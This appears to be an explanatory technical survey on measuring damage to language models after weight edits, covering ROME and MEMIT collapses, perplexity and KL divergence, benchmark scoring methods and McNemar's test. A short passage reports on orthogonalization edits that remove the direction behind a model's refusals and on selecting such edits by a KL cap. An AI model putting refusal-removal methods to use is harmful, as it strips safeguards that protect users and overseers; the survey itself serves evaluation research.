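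Perplexity alone doesn't show which abilities a model has kept after editing. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 107 ordinary edits in a row to Llama2-7b, the model ended with a perplexity of 99.8. Its PIQA score had fallen only from 78.5% to 70.7%, but its score on Natural Questions, which asks for facts without offering any options, had fallen from 18.6% to 1.2%. A low perplexity also doesn't mean that the edits worked. After MEMIT was used to make the 107 edits most likely to cause collapse, GPT-2-XL had a low perplexity of 72.92, but only 23 of the edits had taken effect.

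### The cause of the collapses and the repair

The collapses came mainly from the mismatched keys in ROME's code that Gupta and colleagues identified. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found the same mistake independently. To make an edit work in varied contexts, the published method averages the key over several prompts with random text in front of the subject. The code used that average in some parts of the update formula and the key without added text in others.

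For most facts, the two keys are similar and the mismatch does little harm. The formula divides by a number that depends on both keys. In GPT-2-XL, this number averaged 9.60 for ordinary edits but 0.04 for edits that caused collapse. Dividing by 0.04 makes an update 240 times as large as dividing by 9.60.

Yang and colleagues also explained why certain facts were affected. In nearly all of the GPT-2-XL and GPT-J cases, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt, as in "France is a part of the". The first token has no text before it, and its activations in these models are very different from those at later positions. Adding text in front moves the subject out of the first position, so the averaged key is very different from the plain one. When they put random text before the problem prompts, the odd keys became normal.

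Llama2-7b avoids this collapse because it adds a special marker before every input, so the subject never comes first. When the researchers removed the marker, it collapsed on such facts too. The 21 cases in which Llama2-7b did collapse involve subjects that end in a period, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr.", and remain unexplained.

The repair was to use the averaged key everywhere. Yang and colleagues applied both versions to the facts that had caused collapse and reported the worst perplexity on 50 ME-PPL sentences:

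| Model | Unedited | Original code | Repaired code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 68.77 | 26,084.66 | 70.71 |
| GPT-J | 49.04 | 25,909.24 | 51.77 |
| Llama2-7b | 33.18 | 10,574.76 | 33.20 |

The repair solved the problem as measured by perplexity, but the repaired edits often failed to change the fact. On these cases, GPT-2-XL gave the new answer only 5% of the time, GPT-J 31% and Llama2-7b 19%. The repaired code attached the new fact to the averaged key, but an ordinary prompt with the subject at the start still produced the unusual key. When Yang and colleagues also put random text before the test prompts, the rates rose to 100%, 100% and 91%.

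Gupta and colleagues made the same repair to the code and then applied 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J without a sudden collapse. The model still deteriorated gradually, because the repair does not stop damage from overlapping keys from accumulating.

Large average rises in perplexity still appear in recent work. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, measured perplexity on 70,000 tokens of WikiText-2 after single ROME edits. The mean rose from 17.80 to 44.51 in GPT-2 XL, but only from 9.46 to 9.59 in Llama-3.2 and from 7.43 to 8.07 in Qwen2.5. The GPT-2 XL mean is hard to interpret because one edit produced a perplexity of 21.8 million, which alone would add more than 4,600 to an average over all 4,700 edits in the study. The reported mean must therefore exclude that edit or cover some smaller group of edits. Either way, a developer can't tell from a mean whether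 most edits did moderate damage or a few did severe damage, so the median and the worst cases are more useful.

### What an average over tokens hides

Perplexity is itself an average over tokens, which creates a similar problem within a single text. Suppose a model's average loss is 2 nats and an edit adds 3 nats to 1% of the tokens. Each of those tokens becomes about 20 times less likely, and the model may have lost some ability completely. Yet the average loss rises only to 2.03, and perplexity from 7.39 to about 7.61. The ProFS edit to GPT-2 raised perplexity by about 9%, or 0.09 nats per token. The same rise could come from a slight loss on every token or from a loss of 3 nats on 3% of them.

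An ability can depend on very few tokens. In long government reports, *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) found that 1.42% of tokens could be predicted well only by using text from far back in the document. Perplexity over all tokens is therefore a poor guide to how well models understand long documents, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), but perplexity on just the tokens that depend on distant text does track performance.

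*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes how to pick tokens that depend on distant context. A reference model scores each token twice, once with the full document and once with only a nearby chunk, and the tester keeps the tokens that are much easier to predict with the full document. Texts with fewer than ten such tokens gave unstable results. After a safety edit, a developer could similarly compute perplexity only on tokens that depend on an ability worth protecting. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) takes a similar approach with pairs of prompts, checking how much of the difference in perplexity comes from the few words that matter.

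*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging can hide errors when a model copies strings of zeros and ones. If a transformer of a common type can copy some endlessly long string with complete confidence, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly while its log-perplexity on them approaches zero. One example is a string of zeros that ends in a one. As the string gets longer, the final digit has less influence on the model's output, until the model copies it as another zero. If the model gives the correct last digit a probability of one in a million, the loss on that digit is 13.8 nats, but over 10,000 digits this adds only about 0.0014 nats to the average loss.

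Perplexity also mixes accuracy with confidence. For a model that answers two-way questions with accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer a probability of q, the average loss is

−a log q − (1 − a) log(1 − q)

A model that is 80% accurate with a confidence of 0.99 has a perplexity of 2.53. If an edit reduces its accuracy to 70% and its confidence to 0.7, perplexity falls to 1.84, an apparent improvement. Perplexity can also rise when an edit makes a model less confident without changing any of its answers.

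### When gains and losses cancel

Losses on some tokens can also cancel gains on others. Dutta and colleagues demonstrated this by adding random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama2-13b's chat version, with the noise as likely to raise a value as to lower it:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Perplexity | KL divergence | Tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.70 | 0.00 | 61.3% |
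| 1 | 5.70 | 0.20 | 58.2% |
| 3 | 5.70 | 1.86 | 42.5% |
| 5 | 5.70 | 5.67 | 21.5% |

The cancellation would not be this exact in a real model, because its probabilities must add up to one and rescaling them after adding the noise would raise the average loss. But Dutta and colleagues also compared real models before and after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely. The changes in log-probability on individual tokens were roughly symmetric around zero, and perplexity barely changed even though the predictions did.

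MEMIT also seems to change a model's output without raising its perplexity much. After Holmov and colleagues used it to edit 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL at once, perplexity rose only from 17.80 to 17.90, but KL divergence showed that the model's output had shifted from the original. Some of that shift was probably intended, because the samples came from a dataset of facts meant for editing.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, measured the KL divergence between the original and edited models' outputs on unrelated prompts. They made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT, which has a setting for how strongly it protects other facts, and lowered that setting in steps to one ten-thousandth of its starting value. KL rose from 0.015 to 0.552, and the share of prompts on which the two models had the same top token fell from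 95.4% to 74.1%. But one of the usual locality scores fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%, and another rose slightly.

KL's higher sensitivity matters when comparing methods. AlphaEdit looked about as safe as MEMIT by the usual score (87.2% against 87.7%), but its KL was 0.63, compared with 0.43 for MEMIT. Across ten editing methods, the ranking by KL was also fairly consistent from one set of facts to another, while the rankings by the usual scores were not. However, Liu and colleagues varied a setting that limits how much the edit disturbs the model internally, so their experiment shows that KL detects change, but not that the change is harmful. A method can also get a low KL by doing very little. WISE had the lowest KL on one set of facts, 0.09, but inserted the new fact in only 18% of cases, compared with 97% for MEMIT.

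### Reading a KL value

An edit with a small KL can still change a model's answer if the top two options were close before the edit. If a model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 and an edit swaps them, its preferred answer changes but the KL is only 0.02 nats. If it gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 and an edit lowers this to 0.80, the answer stays the same even though the KL is 0.18 nats, nine times as large.

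Over a whole test this evens out to some extent, because larger shifts change more of the answers that were close calls. In the compression experiments, average KL on MMLU had a rank correlation of 0.981 with the share of flips, the questions that only one of the two models gets right. Those experiments made many small changes throughout a model, and an edit that concentrates its effect on one subject might not follow the same pattern. Average KL can also hide a concentrated effect, just as perplexity can. For example, if KL is 3 nats on 1% of tokens and zero elsewhere, the average is 0.03 nats.

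Overlap between the two models' top tokens is easier to interpret than KL divergence. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports both, measuring overlap for the top one, five and ten tokens. Similar KL values can correspond to very different levels of overlap. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a KL of 0.54 went with 74% agreement on the top token for one set of facts, while a KL of 0.59 went with 46% for another.

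Both measures describe a single prediction step. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction at the end of a prompt doesn't capture everything about the answer that follows. A model could begin its replies exactly as before and become incoherent three sentences later.

### The choice of text

A perplexity value can only be interpreted alongside the text it was measured on. Unedited GPT-2-XL, for example, scores 17.80 on WikiText-2 and 68.39 on ME-PPL sentences. Length probably explains part of the gap. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) found in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* that short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones. A model also has little context for predicting the first few words of an isolated sentence.

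Even on the same text, perplexity depends on how the tester divides it. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a 4,500-token document and a model with a 2,048-token context window. If the tester cuts the document into pieces that don't overlap, the tokens at the start of each piece are harder to predict because the model has no earlier context for them. Overlapping windows reduce this problem and usually give a lower perplexity. A before-and-after comparison is therefore valid only if the tester uses the same text and procedure for both models.

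Testers also need to measure perplexity on human writing, not on the edited model's own output. Wang and colleagues found that repetition lowers perplexity, and the collapsed models that Gupta and colleagues studied often repeated a single word, so their output could get an excellent score.

Deciding what the text should cover is harder. Yang and colleagues found that using fewer sentences made little difference to how well perplexity tracked task scores, so 50 are enough to catch a collapse. But 50 sentences contain only about 1,100 words, which may not cover a specialist subject at all. ME-PPL consists of single English sentences, so it can't show whether a model has lost its Portuguese or its ability to follow a long conversation. WikiText-2 has longer passages but little dialogue or code. Computing perplexity separately on forget, adjacent and generic text helps locate a loss, though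 each figure is still an average.

### Edits selected for low KL

Many developers use KL to choose an edit and then report the same KL as evidence that the edit is safe. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) capped first-token KL at 0.1 when selecting edits, and the 24 direction-based edits it selected had a median KL of 0.080, with seven within 0.01 of the cap. A search that can strengthen an edit by accepting a higher KL will tend to approach the cap, so the final KL reflects the cap more than how little the method disturbs the model.

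Other methods build the measure into the edit. *KLOD* (2026) presents a method designed to train in a new fact while leaving the rest of the model's output distribution unchanged, and CrispEdit restricts its updates to directions that barely affect KL on a reference text. This is a sensible way to reduce damage, but because these methods are designed to keep KL low on text like that used in the edit, a low KL there is weak evidence about text they never used.

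Holmov and colleagues found a case where KL improved while perplexity got worse. They wanted to undo ROME and MEMIT edits without knowing which facts had changed, so they trained a mask that sets a small share of the edited weights to zero. They trained it to restore the original facts while keeping KL from the original model low. When they applied the mask to the MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL, KL fell, and the masked model appeared closer to the original than the edited one had been. But its perplexity on WikiText-2, which wasn't used in training, rose from 17.90 to 19.00. In Llama-3.2 it rose from 10.78 to 12.53. The mask had probably repaired the predictions that the KL covered but made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. A developer who selects an edit by KL therefore needs to judge it on different text, and with at least one measure that wasn't used to select it.

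## Benchmark suites before and after an edit

To supplement perplexity, developers usually run a benchmark suite, a collection of tests covering several abilities, on both the original model and the edited one. Comparing the scores test by test can reveal a loss in one ability that barely changes perplexity, which is an average. But the size of the measured loss depends heavily on how the tester scores the answers, and many published results for edited models use the more forgiving method.

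### What a suite contains

A broad suite has at least one test for each of these abilities:

| Ability | Common tests | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, ARC | Answer exam questions, which in ARC are about school science |
| Common sense | HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA | Pick a sensible ending, work out whom a pronoun refers to, or choose a practical way to do something |
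| Reasoning | BBH, GPQA Diamond | Solve logic and language puzzles, or answer graduate-level science questions |
| Mathematics | GSM8K, MATH-500 | Solve school word problems or competition problems |
| Instruction following | IFEval, IFBench | Obey instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Avoid repeating popular misconceptions |

Benchmark suites vary widely. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) used LAMBADA and HellaSwag to check edited models for general damage. The two tests could distinguish more disruptive editing methods from less disruptive ones, but the paper concluded that wider testing was still desirable. *UNICOMP* (Von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a study of model compression, used more than 40 datasets.

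### Two ways of scoring an answer

In likelihood scoring, the tester gives the model the question, computes the probability the model assigns to each of the fixed options, and counts the most probable option as its answer, so the model doesn't write anything. If the options are phrases rather than letters, testers often divide each log-probability by the phrase's length, because long phrases are less probable than short ones.

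In generation scoring, the model writes its own answer, often using greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. A program then extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one. For code, the program runs what the model wrote, and for open questions, another model may grade the answer.

An edit can ruin a model's score on generated answers and leave its likelihood score intact. Suppose the original model gives the options A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and A is correct. An edit then cuts all four to a twentieth of their old values and gives most of the remaining probability to a stray punctuation mark. Likelihood scoring still marks the model right because A is three times as probable as B, but a user who asks the question gets the punctuation mark.

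The two methods also differ in how low a score can go. A generated score can fall to zero, but guessing among four options gives 25% on average, so a model that scored 60% before the edit keeps about 40% of its score even if the edit has destroyed the model.

### The same model scored both ways

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, removed eight attention layers or eight MLP layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct. Taking out a layer's attention part has the same effect as zeroing all its heads, so this was an ablation, though a far larger one than a safety edit would normally use. Some of the scores were as follows:

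| Test | Scoring | Original | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Likelihood | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
| WinoGrande | Likelihood | 78.8 | 80.0 | 71.1 |
| Average of five multiple-choice tests | Likelihood | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| GSM8K | Generation | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| NQ-Open (short factual answers) | Generation | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| MBPP (short programs) | Generation | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
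| Average of five generation tests | Generation | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |

The multiple-choice tests alone don't show the damage from removing eight attention layers. The edited model scored slightly higher than the original on those tests, but it lost a quarter of its GSM8K score and nearly all its ability to write short programs.

He and colleagues looked for the source of the difference by running the unpruned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on a text, replacing one layer at a time with its pruned version, and measuring how much the output changed. The residual vector kept almost the same direction, except at the first and last layers, and so did the vector of raw next-token scores. The probabilities changed much more because a model computes them by exponentiating the raw scores, so a shift of 2 in the gap between two tokens' scores changes the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of 7.4. A multiple-choice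 test uses only the probabilities of the few option tokens, which stayed comparatively stable, and it uses them only once. In generation, each wrong token also becomes part of the model's input, so errors compound.

GSM8K and MMLU differ in more than their scoring, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the format. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, isolated it by asking the same questions in both formats. They pruned Qwen3-8B with Wanda, setting the least important half of its weights to zero. The test had 200 questions in each of nine languages, and each question came with a passage containing the answer. As a fraction of the accuracy that could be lost in each format, the drop was 0.21 when the model wrote its answer freely and 0.05 when the tester compared the likelihoods of four options. When the prompt listed the options but the model still wrote the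 answer, the drop was 0.10.

Of the questions that the original model got right in both formats, the pruned model got about 28% right only when it could choose from a list. The share was 12% in English and 50% in Bengali. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427", while the pruned model wrote "the 15th century" but still picked the right date from a list. In such cases, the first token of the correct answer had typically dropped from first to third or fourth in the model's ranking of possible tokens.

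The edited model mostly kept its ability to produce the right answers. On a subset of the questions, greedy accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with a right answer among ten random samples barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. Putting one worked example in the prompt cut the loss in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5. Part of the drop in generation scores therefore comes from the form of the model's answers, which a better prompt can repair, but a user who asks once without an example is still less likely to get the right answer.

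Wen and colleagues also found the gap in Mistral and Phi models, but in the Qwen3 family only the 8B and 14B versions clearly showed it. In the smaller Qwen3 versions, the ability to recognise answers declined as fast as the ability to produce them. For a small model, a likelihood score may be a better guide to damage than the gap in other models suggests.

Benchmark scores from badly damaged models need more careful interpretation. Badkur and Dak added random noise to the attention weights in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With strong noise, the model kept 47.4% of its original MMLU score under likelihood scoring and 4.4% under greedy generation, where 93.1% of its outputs contained no answer that the program could extract. The model normally scores above 60% on MMLU, so keeping 47.4% of that leaves a score of about 30%, which is close to guessing. The model's ability to generate answers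 certainly collapsed, but the likelihood score is poor evidence that much of its knowledge survived.

An edit's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the test checks the model's answer. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) made 1,000 edits with MEND, in which a small trained network turns a gradient into a weight change. The new answer was more probable than the old one for 51.5% of the edits, but the model wrote the new answer and not the old one within 50 tokens for only 1.8%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found a similar drop for every method it tested when the model had to continue from its own tokens during the answer instead of being given the correct ones.

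### Knowledge edits

Two studies from 2024 ran benchmark suites on models after factual edits. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) edited GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2. They used the closed-form methods ROME and MEMIT, the trained method MEND, and KN, which finds the neurons linked to a fact and adds scaled word vectors to them. They tested the edited models on eight tasks, including mathematics, summarisation and sentiment analysis, without worked examples.

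A single KN edit reduced Llama 1's scores to nearly zero on all eight tasks. Three of those tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score near zero means the model had stopped giving recognisable answers. Gu and colleagues could detect this because they had the models generate text. Likelihood scoring would probably have put the same model near 50% on those three tasks.

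With ROME, scores fluctuated but declined more gradually as edits accumulated. With MEND and MEMIT, which can insert many facts in one operation, larger batches generally did more harm. Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to the size of the weight changes. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 10% of the elements in the edited matrix had changed by more than 17.1% of their original value. After 15 edits, 52.2% had changed by that much.

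RECT is meant to limit the collateral damage from an edit. It keeps only the 40% of elements in an update that change most in relative terms and sets the rest to zero. The edits kept over 94% of their effectiveness, and the models did better on summarisation and question answering than after ordinary edits. Sentiment analysis remained a problem. Keeping only 20% of the elements could weaken the edits.

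In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied edits one after another to Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and several other models to measure how many edits a model can take. They tested the models on MMLU, BBH, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and on a toxicity test. With most methods, Llama2-7B's scores stayed intact for up to about 20 edits. They collapsed after fewer than ten edits with KN and declined markedly after more than 20 with ROME. PMET, a closed-form relative of MEMIT, did no visible harm after hundreds of edits. The paper's text lists MEND among the methods that degrade the model, but its figure captions list MEND among those that preserve it.

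After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters. Li, Liu and colleagues call this the muting effect. Likelihood scoring would again be misleading, because it would still assign an answer option to a model that can't write one.

Across six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, ROME edits degraded the larger ones more slowly, but the decline after MEMIT edits didn't depend on size. The paper's conclusion that large models withstand editing better therefore holds for only one of the two methods tested across model sizes. The ROME result fits Hu and colleagues' finding that facts overlap less in larger models.

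Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, also reduced the damage a little. Up to 20 edits, neither the raw nor the tuned Llama2-7B lost much performance. After that, the tuned model's performance declined more slowly, most clearly with MEMIT.

Both 2024 studies now seem to underestimate how many edits a model can take before its performance declines. AlphaEdit later kept Llama 3 8B stable through 3,000 edits, and some of the decline they attribute to ROME may come from the mismatched keys in its code. The studies' advice to test an edited model on more than facts still applies.

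Li, Liu and colleagues also found that editing reduced all the abilities they tested by roughly the same amount, though it weakened safety as well. One would expect this from edits that break the whole model, since an incoherent model fails at everything. A mild edit may not damage abilities so evenly.

A single benchmark score can be misleading. After 100 edits, many methods seemed to improve scores on TruthfulQA and the toxicity test, but Li, Liu and colleagues suspect that the edits had disrupted the model's knowledge so badly that the scores became meaningless. TruthfulQA rewards a model for not choosing popular falsehoods, so an edit that erases those falsehoods can raise the score even if the model lacks the correct information.

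### Toxicity projection and orthogonalization

The capability results for ProFS, the toxicity projection, look excellent. Uppaal and colleagues ran seven zero-shot tests on four models before and after the edit:

| Test | Mistral 7B | Mistral-SFT 7B | OPT 6.7B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 83.8 → 81.8 | 85.1 → 84.5 | 66.0 → 64.7 | 65.4 → 63.7 |
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 67.2 → 64.6 | 63.9 → 62.1 | 55.2 → 57.4 | 54.5 → 53.8 |
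| HellaSwag | 61.3 → 61.8 | 61.0 → 62.3 | 50.5 → 50.7 | 49.5 → 51.2 |
| WinoGrande | 74.0 → 71.0 | 72.5 → 71.1 | 65.4 → 65.4 | 64.1 → 63.5 |
| ARC Easy | 80.9 → 80.7 | 81.0 → 80.2 | 65.7 → 65.5 | 66.9 → 67.4 |
| ARC Challenge | 50.2 → 51.0 | 51.4 → 51.9 | 30.6 → 31.1 | 34.0 → 35.2 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 32.4 → 31.4 | 30.2 → 30.4 | 27.6 → 28.0 | 29.0 → 32.6 |
| Average | 64.2 → 63.2 | 63.6 → 63.2 | 51.6 → 51.8 | 51.9 → 52.5 |

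The paper reports an average of 63.59 for the edited Mistral, but the model's seven benchmark scores average 63.2. With either average, the loss is about a point or less, and two of the four models improved slightly.

The individual test results are less reassuring than the averages. BoolQ scores fell in all four models, while HellaSwag and ARC Challenge scores rose in all four. Many of these changes are small enough to be noise, and the two Mistral models share a base, so their results aren't independent. But a change that repeats across models is worth examining, and averaging hides it because the gains offset the losses.

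All seven tests offer fixed options, and the usual software scores them by likelihood. They can't show whether the edited model still writes well. Duan and colleagues supplied some evidence on that when they compared ProFS with their own projection, GLOSS. They didn't run a task suite, but alongside perplexity they measured what they call fluency, a score based on how varied the two-word and three-word sequences in the model's output are. A model that repeats itself scores low:

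| Model | Unedited | ProFS | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.22 | 4.30 | 4.89 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.41 | 5.25 | 5.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.59 | 4.72 | 5.42 |
| GPT-J 6B | 5.10 | 4.33 | 4.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.44 | 4.24 | 5.17 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.40 | 4.22 | 4.94 |

GPT-J appears in both papers, with nearly the same ProFS settings: 500 sentence pairs, ten directions per layer, and edits to roughly the same layers. Its average on the seven tests rose from 51.9 to 52.5, while its fluency fell from 5.10 to 4.33. When Duan and colleagues removed a random subspace as a control, fluency fell only to 4.92, so the larger drop under ProFS isn't just the effect of removing any subspace.

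This is the closest these studies come to showing the scoring gap after a safety edit, but fluency measures repetition, not correctness, and the low numbers for ProFS come from researchers promoting a rival method. Neither team gave the edited models a test such as GSM8K, in which the model must write out an answer that a program can check. All six models lost less fluency with GLOSS than with ProFS, but without task scores, GLOSS's effect on particular abilities is unknown.

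Most of the benchmark evidence on orthogonalization comes from studies that removed the direction behind a model's refusals. Scores on MMLU, ARC and GSM8K changed little, so a developer who ran only those benchmarks would have seen almost no damage, but TruthfulQA scores fell consistently. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of working before they answer, declined more generally, with lower scores on AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition), GPQA Diamond and BBEH (a harder successor to BBH).

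### Why harder tests show larger losses

Compression, which is also supposed to leave a model's abilities alone, offers a parallel case with more data. Von Rad and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B after pruning half its weights with Wanda and, separately, after storing its weights in 4 bits with a method called GPTQ:

| Test | Original | Wanda | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.4 | 40.6 | 61.4 |
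| Global-MMLU-Lite (14 languages) | 56.0 | 40.7 | 49.3 |
| GSM8K | 76.8 | 19.5 | 71.6 |
| MATH-500 | 30.2 | 7.6 | 19.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.3 | 23.3 | 28.3 |
| IFBench | 28.3 | 20.7 | 25.3 |

After pruning with Wanda, the model kept 83.7% of its original knowledge score, 73.0% of its instruction-following score, 68.2% of its multilingual and cultural score, and 40.2% of its reasoning score. The researchers call this pattern a knowledge bias and found it across pruning and distillation, though quantization methods such as GPTQ were a partial exception.

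Some of that contrast arises because raw scores include points a model could earn by guessing. Pruning with Wanda lowered the GPQA Diamond score from 33.3% to 23.3%, which counts as keeping 70% of the score, even though guessing among the four options would earn 25%. On MMLU, the original model scored 36.4 points above guessing and the pruned model scored 15.6 points above it, so the pruned model kept 66% of the raw score but only 43% of the advantage over guessing. The knowledge average stays high partly because it includes tests such as HellaSwag, where the pruned model did better.

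GPTQ is a cleaner example, and its damage is closer in size to that of a careful edit. The MMLU score didn't change, but the score on the same kind of exam in 14 languages fell by 6.7 points, and the MATH-500 score fell by a third. A developer who relied on MMLU and similar knowledge tests in English would have seen almost no damage.

One reason is the ceiling effect. If a model answers nearly every question in a test with room to spare, it can lose some ability and still get them right. A simple model from test theory puts the chance of a correct answer at 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. Suppose an edit reduces ability by 0.5 on this scale:

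| Margin before the edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (very easy) | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| 0 (evenly matched) | 50.0% | 37.8% |
| −4 (very hard) | 1.8% | 1.1% |

The same loss of ability lowers the score by 12 points on the evenly matched questions and by about one point or less on the others. A test that is far too hard is as useless as one that is far too easy, and a suite chosen for one model may work poorly for a stronger or weaker one. GPQA Diamond was too hard for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only eight points above guessing before the edit.

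Ceiling effects don't fully explain why some benchmarks show more damage than others. After Wanda pruning, Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 86.7% to 75.8% on GSM8K and from 75.6% to 42.6% on MATH-500. If all the questions in each test were equally difficult, these drops would correspond to ability losses of about 0.7 and 1.4 on the scale above. By this estimate, the loss on MATH-500's competition problems was about twice as large, even after allowing for the different starting scores.

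Long chains of reasoning probably account for much of the rest. If a solution takes n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the problem with probability pⁿ. An edit that lowers p from 0.99 to 0.98 would be hard to notice on a one-step question. Over ten steps, accuracy falls from 90% to 82%, and over 100 steps, from 37% to 13%.

Von Rad and colleagues suggest that this kind of accumulation explains why even quantized models do worse on difficult reasoning. Real models don't follow pⁿ exactly, because a reasoning model can notice a mistake and go back. It is therefore more robust than the formula implies, unless the edit has also weakened its ability to check its work. Long reasoning also exposes the model to generation failures that likelihood scoring doesn't detect. GPQA Diamond is multiple choice, but a reasoning model that writes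 several pages before choosing an answer can go wrong on any page.

The sample text used to make an edit also affects benchmark scores. Pruning methods run the model on sample text to decide which weights to keep. When von Rad and colleagues chose samples suited to reasoning, the pruned models' reasoning scores improved by up to 50% in relative terms. AlphaEdit's sample of Wikipedia facts may likewise protect factual recall better than mathematics. Wen and colleagues found that samples in all nine test languages raised accuracy in both formats, but the gap between the formats barely changed, going from 43.6 to 43.8 points or the reverse.

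TruthfulQA probably fell for a different reason, because it isn't especially hard and doesn't need long answers. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and medical myths, which are close to subjects safety training teaches models to treat cautiously. The trait that the edit removed may therefore have contributed to the model's original score. If so, the drop partly reflects the edit's intended effect, and only reading the individual answers can separate that part from lost knowledge.

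Toxicity projection similarly overlaps with any test that requires a model to discuss offensive language. Uppaal and colleagues checked for this problem by asking an edited Mistral about the history of a swear word and why certain slurs cause harm. It answered both questions, which suggests that the projection had not removed the concepts along with the vocabulary. But two prompts are too few to measure a loss of this kind, and none of the seven tests in their suite was designed to detect it.

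## Telling real damage from noise

Many score changes after a safety edit are only a point or two, which may be due to chance. For example, when ProFS lowered Mistral 7B's RTE score by 2.6 points, the difference was about seven of the test's 277 questions. A tester can't tell from the totals alone whether such a loss is real, because that depends on how the original and edited models did on each question. To find out whether any other change to the weights would have done the same harm, the tester also needs a control edit.

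### Two scores on the same questions

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly before an edit and 580 after it, a drop of 2 points. The questions are a sample of all those the test could have contained, and another sample would have given slightly different scores. For a model with accuracy p on N questions, the variance of the score is p(1 − p)/N. If the two scores were independent, their variances would add:

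0.60 × 0.40/1,000 + 0.58 × 0.42/1,000 ≈ 0.00048

The standard error is 2.2 points, so chance alone would produce a drop of 2 points or more about 18% of the time. A drop that size would give the tester no reason to suspect damage.

The scores aren't independent, though, because both models answered the same questions. A sample with many easy questions raises both scores, and that luck cancels out in the difference. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, compare this to testing the same patients before and after a treatment. They sort the questions by how both models did:

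| | Edited model right | Edited model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 540 | 60 |
| Original wrong | 40 | 360 |

The 60 losses and 40 gains are flips. Give each question a value of 1 if the model lost it, −1 if the model gained it and 0 otherwise. The average value is the drop in accuracy, b − c, where b = 0.06 is the share of losses and c = 0.04 is the share of gains. The average squared value is b + c, since every flip squares to 1. The variance per question is therefore

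(b + c) − (b − c)² = 0.10 − 0.0004 = 0.0996

Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.0 point, less than half the earlier figure, so the drop is now two standard errors.

### McNemar's test

Quinn McNemar published a test for this situation in 1947. If an edit has no overall effect on accuracy, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. The 900 questions on which the models agree drop out. Kübler and colleagues use an exact, one-sided version, which computes the probability of getting at least as many losses as the tester observed. For 60 losses in 100 flips,

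p = [C(100, 60) + C(100, 61) + … + C(100, 100)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.028

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k flips out of 100. This is below the conventional 5% threshold, so the tester has evidence of a real loss. A two-sided test, which also looks for improvements, doubles p to 0.057 and would miss it. The one-sided version suits a search for damage, provided the tester chose it before seeing the scores.

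A 2-point drop can be strong or weak evidence of damage, depending on the number of flips. With 160 losses and 140 gains, p rises to about 0.14. With 20 losses and no gains, p is about one in a million.

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a loss that really exists. For a true loss δ and a flip rate f, the power at the 5% threshold is approximately

Φ(δ√(N/f) − 1.645)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If an edit really costs 2 points and flips 10% of answers, a test with 1,000 questions detects the loss only 64% of the time. Reaching 80% takes about 1,550 questions. Very small tests can't detect moderate damage at all. As *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out, a two-sided exact test needs at least six flips, all in one direction, which on 60 tasks is a change of 10 points.

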